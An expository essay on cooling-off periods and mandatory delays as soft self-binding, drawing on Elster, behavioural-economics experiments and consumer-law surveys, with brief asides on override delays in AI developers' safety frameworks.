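# Cooling-off periods and mandatory delays as a form of self-binding

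## What a mandatory delay is and how it differs from a ban

A mandatory delay is a rule that sets a fixed minimum time between a decision and its final effect. Some delays make people wait before they act, while others let them act at once and change their minds for a while afterwards. Governments impose delays on purchases, medical procedures and divorces, and some legislatures impose them on their own decisions, mostly on the theory that people who are rushed or feeling strong emotion make choices they would not make a few days later. Scholars often discuss these delays together with self-binding, or precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly.

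Suppose a door-to-door salesman persuades an American homeowner on a Monday evening to pay for a new roof. Under the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, she has until midnight on Thursday to cancel, and if she does nothing, the contract stands. The salesman must give her a cancellation form with the contract. She can cancel by signing the form and posting it before the deadline, without giving a reason, and the seller then has ten days to return her money.

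A three-day cooling-off period restricts a homeowner and a door-to-door roof salesman very little. She can still agree to buy a roof on Monday, even at an unreasonable price and without thinking it over, and he can still sell it to her. The sale just can't become final that night. A ban on selling roofs at the door would spare more people regret, but it would also stop the homeowner who wants the roof on Monday and still wants it on Thursday. The delay leaves her with at most three days of uncertainty.

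### Where a delay sits among the ways of binding oneself

Homer's Ulysses is the standard example of self-binding. Circe warned him that his ship would pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wanted to hear it and live, so he ordered his rowers to tie him to the mast and ignore his commands until the song ended, and he plugged their ears with wax. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture, Pelc writes that he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the poem because the Sirens kill people, but it is less clear in most real cases.

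In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster lists four methods of self-binding: people can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. *Explaining Social Behavior* (Elster, 2007) illustrates the first three with saving. Someone who keeps raiding her savings can join a Christmas club that allows no early withdrawals, choose an account that charges a penalty for them, or buy assets that take a while to sell, so that she has to wait for the money after deciding to spend it. In this later book, the fourth method becomes avoiding cues, as when a person who cannot resist cake picks a restaurant that does not wheel a dessert trolley past the table. The book also adds a fifth method, a reward for holding out.

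A mandatory delay is a form of soft self-binding, which leaves an option open but makes it slower or harder to take. Hard self-binding removes the option, as the ropes did for Ulysses. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, instead treat hardness as a matter of degree that depends on the size of the penalty for giving in. At one end, the penalty is so large that the option is effectively gone; at the other, it is purely psychological, as with a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". A delay can also move along this scale towards a ban. For example, a ten-day wait to buy something available only until Friday removes the option entirely, even if the rule's author intended only a delay.

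Why prefer the soft kind? One reason comes out of an example in the same review. A runner named Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training session, and she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. Before the start she believes that the benefit of running exceeds its cost (B₀ > C₀), and she expects to believe the opposite once she is on the road. The contract leaves her better off only if two conditions hold:

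- The penalty must be large enough to move the later Rachel, so that B₁ + 1,000 > C₁. Otherwise she walks anyway and loses the money.
- The earlier Rachel must be right about the true benefit and cost, so that B > C. Otherwise the contract makes her run when she should have walked.

Bryan and colleagues remark that economists rarely discuss the second condition, though it seems natural that Rachel knows more about how unpleasant running is while she is running than before she starts. The memory of pain fades, so at the starting line she may misjudge how much the run will hurt.

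A ban permanently puts a person's earlier judgment above their later one. That is right for Ulysses facing the Sirens, but wrong whenever the person has learned something since. A delay lets the later judgment prevail if it lasts through the waiting period. This is only weak evidence that the judgment is right, since bad reasons can last too, but the wait does filter out short-lived wishes.

### Three forms of delay

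The roof contract has a rescission window, a period after a contract is made in which one side may reconsider and cancel without giving a reason. Lawmakers also call this a cooling-off period or a right of withdrawal.

A waiting period is a minimum time that must pass between asking for something and getting it, as when a state makes a gun buyer wait some days before collecting the gun. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental paper on how people make formal rules, lists decisions on which governments in various places impose such waits: firearm purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. According to the paper, all of these waits leave a gap between choice and action in which the person can back out.

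The third form applies to groups. Under a second-vote rule, a body must make the same decision twice, with a set period or an election in between.

The types of delay differ in what happens if nobody acts. A homeowner who forgets about her cancellation form still gets the roof, but a gun buyer who never returns to the shop gets no gun, and a legislature that never holds the second vote leaves the law unchanged. A rescission window therefore stops only people who regret the decision enough to fill in a form, while a waiting period or a second vote can also stop people who have merely lost interest. Because they require a further step, waiting periods and second votes also put a greater burden on people who were sure from the start. The type of delay matters most when the decision can't be undone. A seller can refund the price of a roof, but a cancellation window doesn't help after a sterilisation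 or a shooting, so the wait has to come first.

### What the time is for

People often defend a delay by saying that it gives someone time to think, which runs together at least three different effects.

The first is to let a state pass. A hot state is a temporary condition, such as anger, craving or deadline pressure, in which a person chooses differently than before or after it. The vocabulary comes from the economist George Loewenstein, who wrote about visceral states like thirst, fear and the craving for tobacco. Deadline pressure is not visceral in that sense, but it can bend a choice in a similar way. Elster explains why a delay looks like the natural remedy: emotions tend to have a short half-life, so almost any obstacle to acting on them at once could work. (Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now, can reverse a choice with no emotion at all.)

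A rule that makes people wait favors their later, cooler judgment over their first one, and whoever writes the rule should be able to say why. After the Second World War, many Belgians thought the later judgment would be the mistaken one. Experience after the first war had taught them that the public's will to punish collaborators would fade into indifference, so, Elster reports, they wanted the trials to go as fast as possible.

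The second effect of a delay is to give people time to find things out. The homeowner may be calm on Monday but know nothing about roofs. By Thursday she can have two other quotes. The FTC guidance warns that high-pressure selling can leave buyers wishing they had slowed down and done some research. The delay can help in this way even if the homeowner's mood doesn't change, but the information has to exist and she has to look for it.

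The third effect is to let other people react. Her husband comes home and points out that the old roof is two years old. Similarly, voters, courts, journalists or rivals get a chance to object before a public decision is final. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that rules about the timing of legislation are, and should be, a remedy for agency problems, in which legislators serve themselves rather than the public. They also want such rules to counter failures of deliberation, which is closer to the first two effects. A delay can work through other people without changing the decider's mind, but those people must know about the pending decision and have some way to stop it or penalize the decider.

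A rule may do well on one of these and badly on another. If nearly everyone goes ahead after a three-day wait, that is evidence against the claim that a hot state was driving them, but not evidence that the time was useless to spouses or voters.

### Whether an imposed delay is self-binding at all

Elster says that delays seem the most promising answer to emotional decisions, but that people rarely impose them on themselves to counteract passion. He suggests that people may lack the means to do so. Time-lock safes exist, but they were not designed for drinkers.

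His one example of self-binding against passion is covenant marriage, an optional form of marriage in Arkansas, Arizona and Louisiana that is harder to enter and leave. The couple can typically divorce only after two years of separation, instead of the usual six months. Fewer than 1 percent of marrying couples chose this form of marriage.

Elster's best example of a delay working against cravings comes from a cocaine addiction centre in Denver. Doctors in treatment there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke their licences. The centre posted the letter if the doctor tested positive. A doctor could leave the arrangement by submitting a notarised declaration and waiting two weeks, but anyone who withdrew the declaration during that time had to start the wait again. Many patients began the procedure, but according to Elster, none wanted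 to leave for long enough to complete it. He gives no numbers, and doctors who agree to write such a letter are hardly typical, so this is an anecdote, though a telling one.

Elster's word "rare" applies only to delays meant to guard against passion, and he did not base it on a survey. Many people keep no alcohol in the house so that they have to go to the shop for a drink, and Bryan and colleagues find growing evidence that people want commitment devices in general.

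Another possible reason for the rarity, which Elster does not give, is that people in a cold state are poor at predicting how a hot state will affect them. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, a brain-imaging study, cites a finding that smokers who had no craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette once they did. According to *The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*, a literature review, people in a hot state tend to overestimate their self-control. If both are right, hardly anyone will ask for a delay when asking would do some good.

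Public authorities impose waits on abortion, gun purchases, marriage and divorce, and they give consumers a few days to cancel. Elster does not count any of this as self-binding, calling these measures "instances of state paternalism, not of state-assisted self-paternalism". The definition in Bryan and colleagues supports this view, since a person must enter into a commitment device for the sake of his or her own plans, and a homeowner who is given three days to cancel did not ask for them.

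In 1996 Missouri opened a list that compulsive gamblers can sign to ban themselves for life from the state's casino riverboats. The ban is far harsher than a cancellation form, but it is self-binding in the full sense because the gambler chose it. Whether a rule is a ban or a delay is a separate question from whether the person chose it.

Whether people choose a restraint or have it imposed on them affects both how it can be justified and how far the evidence about it applies. The gambler signed up for his restraint, so the state can answer the complaint that it is interfering with him. A state that makes everyone wait has to argue either that it is protecting people from themselves without their asking or that it is protecting somebody else. People who sign up for a restraint mostly know that they have a problem, whereas a universal delay also applies to people who have none, and for them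 the wait may be only a burden. The Denver doctors are therefore a poor guide to what a compulsory two-week wait would do for the general public, and results from compulsory waits are weak evidence about people who would have volunteered.

A parliament with a second-vote rule does not clearly bind itself as Ulysses did, because majorities bind minorities and the present generation binds the next. Elster was once enthusiastic about reading constitutions as self-binding, but he later recanted. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change partly to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view.

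The rule-makers may not be calm either. In September 1789 the French constituent assembly was debating whether to have a second chamber, which would have slowed legislation down. The deputy Adrien Duquesnoy wrote in his journal that the majority would never vote for it, because minds were too "exalted", and that a single assembly in so impetuous a nation could have terrible effects. Still, an organisation can come fairly close to self-binding when the people who adopt the delay are the same people who will later feel the pressure. The less the two groups overlap, the less well the term fits.

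Companies that build AI systems face a version of this choice. Some of them publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet before the developer deploys it. An override is a decision to deploy a model that does not meet the criterion, or to loosen the criterion until it does. A developer could forbid overrides, or it could adopt an override delay, a mandatory delay between proposing an override and carrying it out. An override delay resembles the notice period in Denver, except that the centre held the doctors' letters, whereas a developer that writes its own rule must also enforce the delay on itself.

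## Checking whether the bad judgment will pass during the wait

A delay can stop a bad decision only if something changes during the wait. The person may calm down, learn something, or lose the chance to act. If nothing changes, she will make the same mistake when the wait ends. Anyone writing a delay rule therefore needs to judge what causes the bad decisions and whether that cause will be gone by then.

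People readily assume that a bad judgment will pass during a wait. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, 2,702 Americans made rules for a stranger playing a simple gambling game. The player could open up to 25 boxes and earn $20 for each, but one random box wiped out all the winnings. The rule-makers guessed that the average player would open 12.2 boxes when deciding on the spot and 11.1 after a day to think. In one version they could impose the one-day wait themselves, and 39 percent did. The game makes nobody angry and no news arrives overnight, so the purpose of the wait is unclear. The guesses are also not evidence of what players actually do with an extra day.

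### Anger that fades

Suppose some people make a bad decision in a hot state, such as anger, and that the state is equally likely to end on any given day. Let T be the number of days it lasts on average. If everyone backs out as soon as the state ends, the share of bad decisions that people withdraw within D days is

q(D) = 1 − exp(−D/T)

| Length of the wait (D) | T = 2 days | T = 27 days | T = 365 days |
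|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 3 days | 78% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 7 days | 97% | 23% | 2% |
| 14 days | 99.9% | 40% | 4% |
| 30 days | nearly 100% | 67% | 8% |

The three values of T are illustrations. Anger from a quarrel may have a T close to the first value, and a long grudge may have one close to the last. To stop 90 percent of the bad decisions, a rule has to make people wait about 2.3 times T, which is just under five days for the quarrel and more than two years for the grudge. The FTC's three days would be long enough for most purchases made in a two-day burst of enthusiasm, but for hardly any made during a year-long obsession.

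A real rescission window will probably do worse than the formula predicts, since some people who come to regret a purchase never send in the form. Moods also come back. If someone craves a thing on a quarter of all days, the final decision has a one-in-four chance of falling on one of those days even after a very long wait, so no wait can stop more than about three quarters of that person's bad decisions.

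Economists have used the ultimatum game to test whether anger fades. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many people turn down low offers, which costs them money but punishes the proposer.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 Maastricht students play the ultimatum game over €10. Half of the responders answered at once, and the other half saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire and then answered. The delay raised acceptance of €1 offers from 0 to 66 percent and of €2 offers from 16 to 75 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only just. The content of the questionnaire, which ranged from favourite colours to puzzles to opinions on social justice, made no significant difference. These percentages are based on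 few people, since each group had 42 responders and only some of them received low offers.

A day's wait had much less effect in a larger experiment. For *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (2008), Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz recruited 1,250 people online. Each proposer could offer either five or two of ten units. Responders answered at once and then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash, and others for lottery tickets with the same expected value but a small chance of winning €500.

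| Responders to the low offer | Cash (94 people) | Lottery tickets (112 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at first | 40 | 31 |
| Rejected a day later | 37 | 23 |
| Changed from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Changed from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |

The drop in the lottery group was statistically significant on a one-sided test, while the cash group barely changed. If every switch from rejecting to accepting came from fading anger, T would be about four days in the cash group and a little over two in the lottery group. However, six people in the cash group switched from accepting to rejecting, so some of the changes may be ordinary wavering.

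The reported emotions don't fit well with the idea that anger fades either. When they made their final decision, responders with the low offer still reported more anger than those with an even split, and the levels did not differ significantly between the cash and lottery groups. Nine of the eleven lottery players who changed their minds and accepted gave a reason like "two lottery tickets are better than none". Their anger had apparently not gone away, but over the day some of them decided that it wasn't worth losing the offer over.

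Ten minutes had a large effect in Maastricht and a day had little effect online, possibly because the Maastricht students had not yet given an answer, whereas the online players had to reverse one. Oechssler and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to do that. If so, a waiting period should stop more angry decisions than a rescission window of the same length, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Time to reflect also doesn't affect every choice. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) cites a study by Andersen and colleagues in which it changed nothing in games about sharing money and cheating.

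The responders who accepted may also not have been choosing better. Grimm and Mengel calculate that a proposer who wanted the most money should have offered €5 when responders answered at once and €1 when they had to wait. A quick temper makes the threat of rejection believable, and once proposers know about the delay, they can offer less. A rule that makes people wait before they can strike or sue might also shift bargaining power towards the other side.

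### Expecting today's mood to last

Nothing prevents an excited buyer from going home and thinking it over without a rule. One reason she may not is projection bias, the habit of assuming that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they really will. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave it a simple form. Let u(c,s) be the benefit a person gets from consuming c when she is in state s. If she is now in state s′, she predicts that benefit as

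ũ(c,s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c,s) + α·u(c,s′)

With α = 0 she predicts correctly, and with α = 1 she thinks she will always feel as she does today. Most people are probably in between, and know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far.

Suppose a woman sees a treadmill for $500 during a burst of enthusiasm for exercise. It is worth $900 to her in that mood and $300 in her ordinary one, and she knows that her ordinary mood will return. If α is one half, she predicts that the treadmill will then be worth $600 to her, so she buys it, as she would with any α above one third. If she has to wait until the enthusiasm passes, her estimate falls to $300 and she doesn't buy it.

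Hunger is a useful case because everyone has plenty of experience with it. Loewenstein and colleagues report a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They made the choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, and the snack was to arrive at one of those same two times.

| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Will be hungry | Will be full |
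|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full allowed for only part of the change. Of these workers, 42 percent chose the unhealthy snack, compared with 78 percent of hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry and 26 percent of workers who were full at both times. People make the same error in the other direction when they turn down a good purchase on a flat day because they project their mood onto the future, and a wait would help there too.

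Most delay rules nevertheless target only buying, and Loewenstein and colleagues offer a reason. Someone with a single chance to buy a durable good is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. With many chances, she needs only one enthusiastic day to buy a treadmill, which is usually harder to get rid of than to buy. A waiting period slows the purchase and a rescission window makes it easier to undo, so both reduce the imbalance.

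Whether it works better to make buyers confirm a purchase after a wait or to let them return the goods depends partly on the seller. Michel and Stenzel (2018), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, compare the two policies, assuming that buyers are sometimes keen and sometimes not. If buyers must confirm after a wait and a firm aims its price at keen buyers, only people who are keen on both occasions buy. The firm loses customers and may cut its price to win over everyone else. With a right of return, buyers judge the product once they have it, so they never regret keeping it, but a firm that sells only to the keenest can charge them everything the product is worth to them. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither policy is always better for consumers and that either can fail to help them.

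### Temptation that returns on the day

Present bias works differently because it doesn't depend on a mood. Economists usually model it with two discount factors. The ordinary one, δ, applies to each period of delay, while β, which is below 1, further discounts everything that isn't happening now.

Suppose an action brings a benefit B at once and a cost C one period later. On the spot, a person acts if

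B > βδC

If she has to order one period ahead, both the benefit and the cost lie in the future. She weighs βδB against βδ²C, and dividing both sides by βδ leaves

B > δC

β has dropped out. With B = 80, C = 100, β = 0.7 and δ = 1, she gives in on the spot because 80 is more than 70, and declines in advance because 80 is less than 100. The advance order changes the choice of everyone whose benefit falls between βδC and δC, without any mood having to pass.

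Some field evidence suggests that poor judgment about food can pass during a wait. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* found that employee cafeteria customers whose orders the researchers delayed chose lunches with about 5 percent fewer calories, a marginally significant difference. In a university experiment, people who ordered ahead chose lunches with about 10 percent fewer calories than people who ordered for immediate eating. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, found substantial differences between what people in two grocery delivery programmes chose in advance and what they chose for immediate receipt. About half accepted an offer to be held to their advance choices, but those whose choices shifted most were less likely to accept, which is a problem for schemes that rely on volunteers.

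Now suppose the rule adds a second decision on the day of delivery. The courier arrives with the fruit she ordered and also has cake in the van. The benefit of the cake is now immediate, so β applies again. Since 80 is more than 70, she chooses the cake despite her advance order.

If the second decision only allows her to cancel, she can't end up with the cake, because she never ordered it. But the option to cancel harms her when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose a dental treatment causes her discomfort of 80 on the day and brings a benefit of 100 in the next period. She books it in advance because 100 is more than 80. On the morning of the treatment, she values the benefit at only 70, so she cancels.

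Requiring a second confirmation after the wait helps against anger, because an angry person should decide again once the anger has had time to pass. It can undo the delay's protection against temptation if the tempting thing is within reach by then. A tempted person should decide before that point and stick to the decision.

One way to serve both is to ask for confirmation late in the wait but before delivery. If she orders on day 0, confirms on day 5 and receives the goods on day 7, then anger with a T of two days will have faded in 92 percent of cases by the time she confirms, and β won't affect her choice because both benefit and cost are still to come. The gap between confirmation and delivery could perhaps be shorter than two days. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment by McClure and colleagues in which people choosing between small rewards showed strong present bias when the first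 reward was immediate and no detectable bias when all the rewards were delayed by a further ten minutes. Ten minutes may not be enough for a purchase as large as a sports car, though.

### Waiting without committing

According to the algebra, a person who hears about a choice, waits, and then decides on the day should choose as she would have without the wait, because she faces the same B, C and β. Imas and colleagues tested this and found that people often choose differently after waiting.

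They had 122 online workers count zeros in tables over two one-hour work periods, for $20. The workers could do 40 tables in the first hour or put some off, and in most versions of the choice, postponed work grew, by up to 50 percent. Four groups faced the same choices:

- The first group chose immediately and started work. They put 30.4 tables on average in the first hour.
- The second group saw the options, waited an hour and then chose. They put in 35.4.
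- The third group chose at once, with a binding choice, for work that began an hour later. They put in 31.6.
- The fourth group waited an hour before seeing the options. They put in 29.1, about the same as the first group.

The third group placed the kind of advance order that should overcome present bias, but it barely helped. Waiting with the options in view helped more. Imas and colleagues think people used the hour to imagine how a second hour full of counting would feel, and so realized that putting the work off was a bad trade. The fourth group's results support this, since an hour without the options made no difference. In a separate laboratory study of 72 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who had no phones and no contact with others, waiting produced a similar rise, from 29.6 to 33.8 tables. Participants who had waited did no better than the others on a short test of reflective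 thinking that they had not seen before, so the wait had not made them more careful in general.

The third study took place at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The 258 customers each received a coupon that was worth one bag of flour at first and gained a bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Among customers who could redeem the coupon immediately, 25 percent took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day. This evidence is weaker because customers in the first group were already in the shop, while those in the second had to come back and trust the shopkeeper to honour the coupon. Imas and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

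The online groups had only about 30 people each, and counting zeros for an afternoon is very different from deciding on a divorce or a loan. The researchers leave open how long a wait has to be and whether people get used to it. But if thinking about the particular choice is what helps, as the fourth group's result suggests, the wait should start only once the person has the actual terms. If it starts when she first expresses vague interest, it may end before she has anything to think about.

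Longer waits may work differently. Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, found that people who learned of a choice a month before making it chose more patiently, though Imas and colleagues object that a month also gives people time to pick up relevant information. Fishbach told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that people learn from waiting that they value the thing, since otherwise they would not be waiting. This helps if the aim is to get them to hold out for a bigger prize, but with an unwise purchase it might strengthen the wish that the rule was supposed to weaken. The lottery experiments don't settle whether it does.

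### Pressure that stays

Some bad decisions come from a pressure that will be just as strong when the wait ends. Suppose an AI developer's new model fails a release criterion shortly after a rival starts selling a stronger model, and managers propose overriding the criterion. After a two-week wait, the rival's model is still on sale and may have taken more customers, so anyone who was convinced by the argument for an override will probably find it more convincing. In the fading formula, T is very large and q is close to zero.

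Deadlines are a special case because the pressure ends on a known date. If a launch is ten days away, managers who wait three days will face the same decision with less time and more anxiety. A fifteen-day wait would remove the pressure, but they would miss the launch.

Waiting can still help if it brings information. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed overrides would be mistakes, and two weeks of further testing would expose half of them. If the managers act on the results, the delay stops ten bad overrides. Without the tests, it stops none and still holds up the 80 sound ones. The rule therefore has to specify who will run the tests and who will read the results.

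A rule-maker who isn't sure which cause is at work can look at when people withdraw. If half of the bad decisions come from a state with a T of two days and half from one with a T of a year, a three-day wait stops 39 percent of them, a fourteen-day wait 52 percent and a thirty-day wait 54 percent. Nearly all the withdrawals come in the first week or so, and a longer wait adds little. If withdrawals instead cluster just after a test report or a second quote arrives, people are probably responding to the new information, and it makes more sense to end the wait when that information arrives than after a fixed number of days. The rule-maker can't tell from the dates whether the people who went ahead were right. Some had good reasons from the start, and others may have been under a pressure that would outlast any reasonable wait.

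## Cancelling after the sale: cooling-off periods in consumer contracts

Britain gave people who bought on instalments a right to cancel in 1964, and Michigan passed a similar law a year later. Cooling-off periods have since spread to gym memberships, dance lessons, timeshares and online shopping. Most of the evidence suggests that few buyers use them.

### When the clock starts and who pays

The homeowner who signed for a roof on Monday may have two separate rights to cancel. One comes from the FTC's rule on door-to-door sales, and the other from the Truth in Lending Act, which gives people three business days to cancel many deals that use their home as security. Sovern (2014) explains in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that the act covers many building jobs because state law often gives a contractor an automatic claim on a house he has worked on.

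The table compares these rules with the European Union's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive and a rule from the Australian state of Victoria, as Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) described it.

| Type of sale | Length | Clock starts | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door, US | 3 business days | Signing | None |
| Credit secured on a home, US | 3 business days | Signing or receipt of the required disclosures, whichever is later | None, but the borrower hands back anything received |
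| Online and doorstep, EU | 14 days | Delivery for goods, signing for services | Usually return postage, plus any value lost through more than basic testing |
| Used car from a dealer, Victoria (2009) | 3 business days | Signing | A$100 or 1% of the price, whichever is greater |

Someone who orders a treadmill online in Europe can unpack and test it before deciding whether to keep it, because the cooling-off period starts at delivery. A period that starts at signing mostly gives buyers time to reconsider the price and the salesman's promises, since sellers often don't deliver the goods until it ends. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, 82 percent of buyers said their purchase arrived after the three-day cooling-off period had ended.

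Sellers would gain by keeping quiet about the right to cancel, so some laws penalise them for it. Under the Truth in Lending Act, the cancellation period does not start until the borrower has received notice of the right. In Victoria, a doorstep buyer normally had ten days to cancel, but six months if the seller left out the notice.

Some goods are hard to return. When the FTC asked for comments on its cooling-off rule in 2009, the only merchant to object sold fresh fish. He complained that several weeks would pass before he could reclaim a cancelled order, so the customer could keep the fish for free.

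### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's three research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period: 1,735 home-improvement contractors, 100 gyms and 40 debt-management firms. Two hundred businesses agreed to answer, none of them debt-management firms, and 155 said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Together, the 155 had handed out at least 162,546 notices.

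Of these sellers, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. One seller in ten gave no number and used words like "very few".

Only about one business in nine took part, and those that did may treat their customers better than the rest. Fourteen respondents volunteered that other sellers used high-pressure methods or that customers had complained about them. Sovern also could not survey sellers who worked only door to door, the original target of these laws, because so few remained.

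Two surveys from 1981 suggest that buyers rarely cancelled direct-selling purchases. In one survey of more than 1,400 consumers, hundreds had bought something at the door, at a product party or at work, but none had used the FTC's rule to cancel. Very few of these buyers were unhappy within three days, which may be enough to explain why none used the rule. In the other survey, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that buyers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days, including cancellations that did not rely on the rule.

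Latitude Research interviewed 1,500 consumers by telephone for Consumer Affairs Victoria, and the agency estimated that about 8 percent had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This figure looks higher than Sovern's, but it is a share of people rather than contracts, and each person may have signed several. Victoria's rules also covered many more kinds of sale than Sovern's survey.

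Victorians who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the period ran out. The early cancellations would make sense if a sales pitch wears off quickly. The late ones are harder to explain that way, because cancellations should then become less frequent as the days pass. Some of these late cancellers had probably decided days earlier and put off the paperwork.

The Latitude researchers also interviewed 22 traders face to face and, at greater length by telephone, 32 consumers who had either cancelled or kept a purchase they were unhappy with. Traders accepted cooling-off periods for most kinds of sale, but objected to them for retirement villages and building contracts because hardly anyone used them in those sales. Negotiations take so long that people with doubts usually withdraw before they sign. Most of Sovern's respondents were building contractors, so some of the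 low cancellation rates he found may have the same harmless cause.

Sovern also looked at how buyers learn of the right, comparing 106 sellers who told customers about it with 51 who relied on the written notice alone.

| Sellers' reports | Written notice only | Written and spoken notice |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer ever cancels | 53% | 27% |
| At least 1% of buyers cancel | 20% | 43% |

The difference was statistically significant, and Sovern recommends that laws require sellers to mention the right aloud. One seller who didn't mention it worried that doing so might "induce a cancellation".

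The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Sovern counted eleven vague answers, such as "very few", as cancellation rates of 1 to 5 percent, and all eleven came from sellers who mentioned the right. If those sellers meant less than 1 percent, the 43 percent falls to about 33. Sellers also were not randomly assigned to mention the right or not. One respondent said he brought it up when a customer was hesitating, and hesitant customers are more likely to cancel anyway. The first row doesn't depend on how Sovern counted the vague answers, and it fits with plenty of evidence that people don't read contracts.

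### Whether the right keeps sellers honest

Few cancellations could also be a sign of success. If salesmen know that a bullied customer can cancel, they may stop bullying, and then few customers will want to cancel. Some testimony given before the FTC adopted its rule supports this. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association said that his group had not received a single complaint about home sales since the state's cooling-off law took effect in July 1970. The evidence from Michigan was less encouraging. The state's consumer council had received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, and only seven of the buyers who complained had tried to cancel in time.

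Sovern finds it implausible that cooling-off periods deter unscrupulous merchants, because merchants are unlikely to fear cancellations that rarely happen. But cancellations would also be rare if the threat of them worked. Deterrence depends on how many buyers would cancel if a seller bullied them.

Suppose a hard sell produces extra sales, each worth m to the seller if it stands, and each cancellation costs him k. If a share c of these extra buyers cancel, the hard sell still pays as long as

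(1 − c)·m > c·k, or c < m/(m + k)

If a seller earns $1,000 on each pressured sale that stands and loses $100 on each one cancelled, the hard sell pays unless more than 91 percent of the pressured buyers cancel. If he loses $1,000 on each cancellation, it stops paying once half of them cancel. A right to cancel can therefore deter a seller if cancellations are expensive for him, or if nearly everyone he pressures cancels.

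Neither seems likely for the sellers in Sovern's survey. Of these, 65 percent said the right to cancel had cost their business nothing, and 18 percent said it had cost very little. The reported costs are low partly because so few buyers cancel, but a contractor who has not yet started work probably loses little when one does. Consumer Affairs Victoria also warns that traders have little reason to avoid cancellations that cost them almost nothing, and that rogue traders may ignore the right or mislead buyers about it. Letting a car dealer keep 1 percent of the price after a cancellation weakens deterrence because it both reduces the dealer's loss and discourages the buyer from cancelling.

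The 1981 consumer survey roughly compared states with and without a right to cancel telephone sales. In states with the right, 77 percent of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70 percent elsewhere, but the samples were small. People in states without the right were slightly more likely to think they had it than people in states with it.

### How the window can help the seller

A right to cancel may even make doorstep selling worse. In *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012), Hoeppner argues that it gives the seller a reason to keep the buyer committed until the cooling-off period has ended. Hoeppner points to the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that sales organisations had responded to cooling-off laws by getting customers to fill in the sales agreement themselves. People like to act consistently with what they have written, so a buyer who has filled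 in her own agreement is less likely to back out.

Signing also feels safer when the buyer believes she can cancel. But cancelling takes effort and means admitting a mistake. Hoeppner expects the inconvenience and the psychology to reinforce each other, so that too many people sign and too few cancel.

This prediction comes from laboratory psychology, and there is less evidence for its first half, that the right to cancel makes buyers more willing to buy, than for its second, that people stay with what they have. When Sovern asked sellers about the first, 58 percent said the right had no such effect and 31 percent said it did, although sellers may not know. In an experiment he describes on the second, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap them. About nine in ten kept what they had been given. Sovern also cites Lynch and Zauberman, who argue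 that people buy something expecting to cancel it later and then feel that they don't have the time.

### Where the right is worth its cost

The right to cancel may still help the people who use it. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), defends it in some cases, although he thinks European law grants it far too freely. He sees its main benefit as releasing people from contracts that are worth less to them than they cost. Sellers have to handle the cancellations and face uncertainty until the cancellation period ends, and in a competitive market they pass these costs on to all their customers. He cites a study in which a tenth of customers made 40 percent of the withdrawals, so careful buyers may be paying for habitual returners.

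Eidenmüller would keep a compulsory right to cancel doorstep sales, because surprise and pressure can distort a buyer's choice for a short time. He argues that the law should not leave buyer and seller to decide whether the contract includes this right, because a buyer who is too flustered to refuse the purchase also can't judge whether a right to cancel it is worth paying for.

Online shopping is different, he argues, because the buyer is calm at home but can't tell whether the shoes will fit. He would require sellers to let her choose between buying without a right of withdrawal and paying slightly more to have one. The extra price works like an insurance premium, which only the people who want the insurance pay. Shoppers might misjudge whether they need it, but Eidenmüller expects them to learn because they buy online often and usually buy cheap things.

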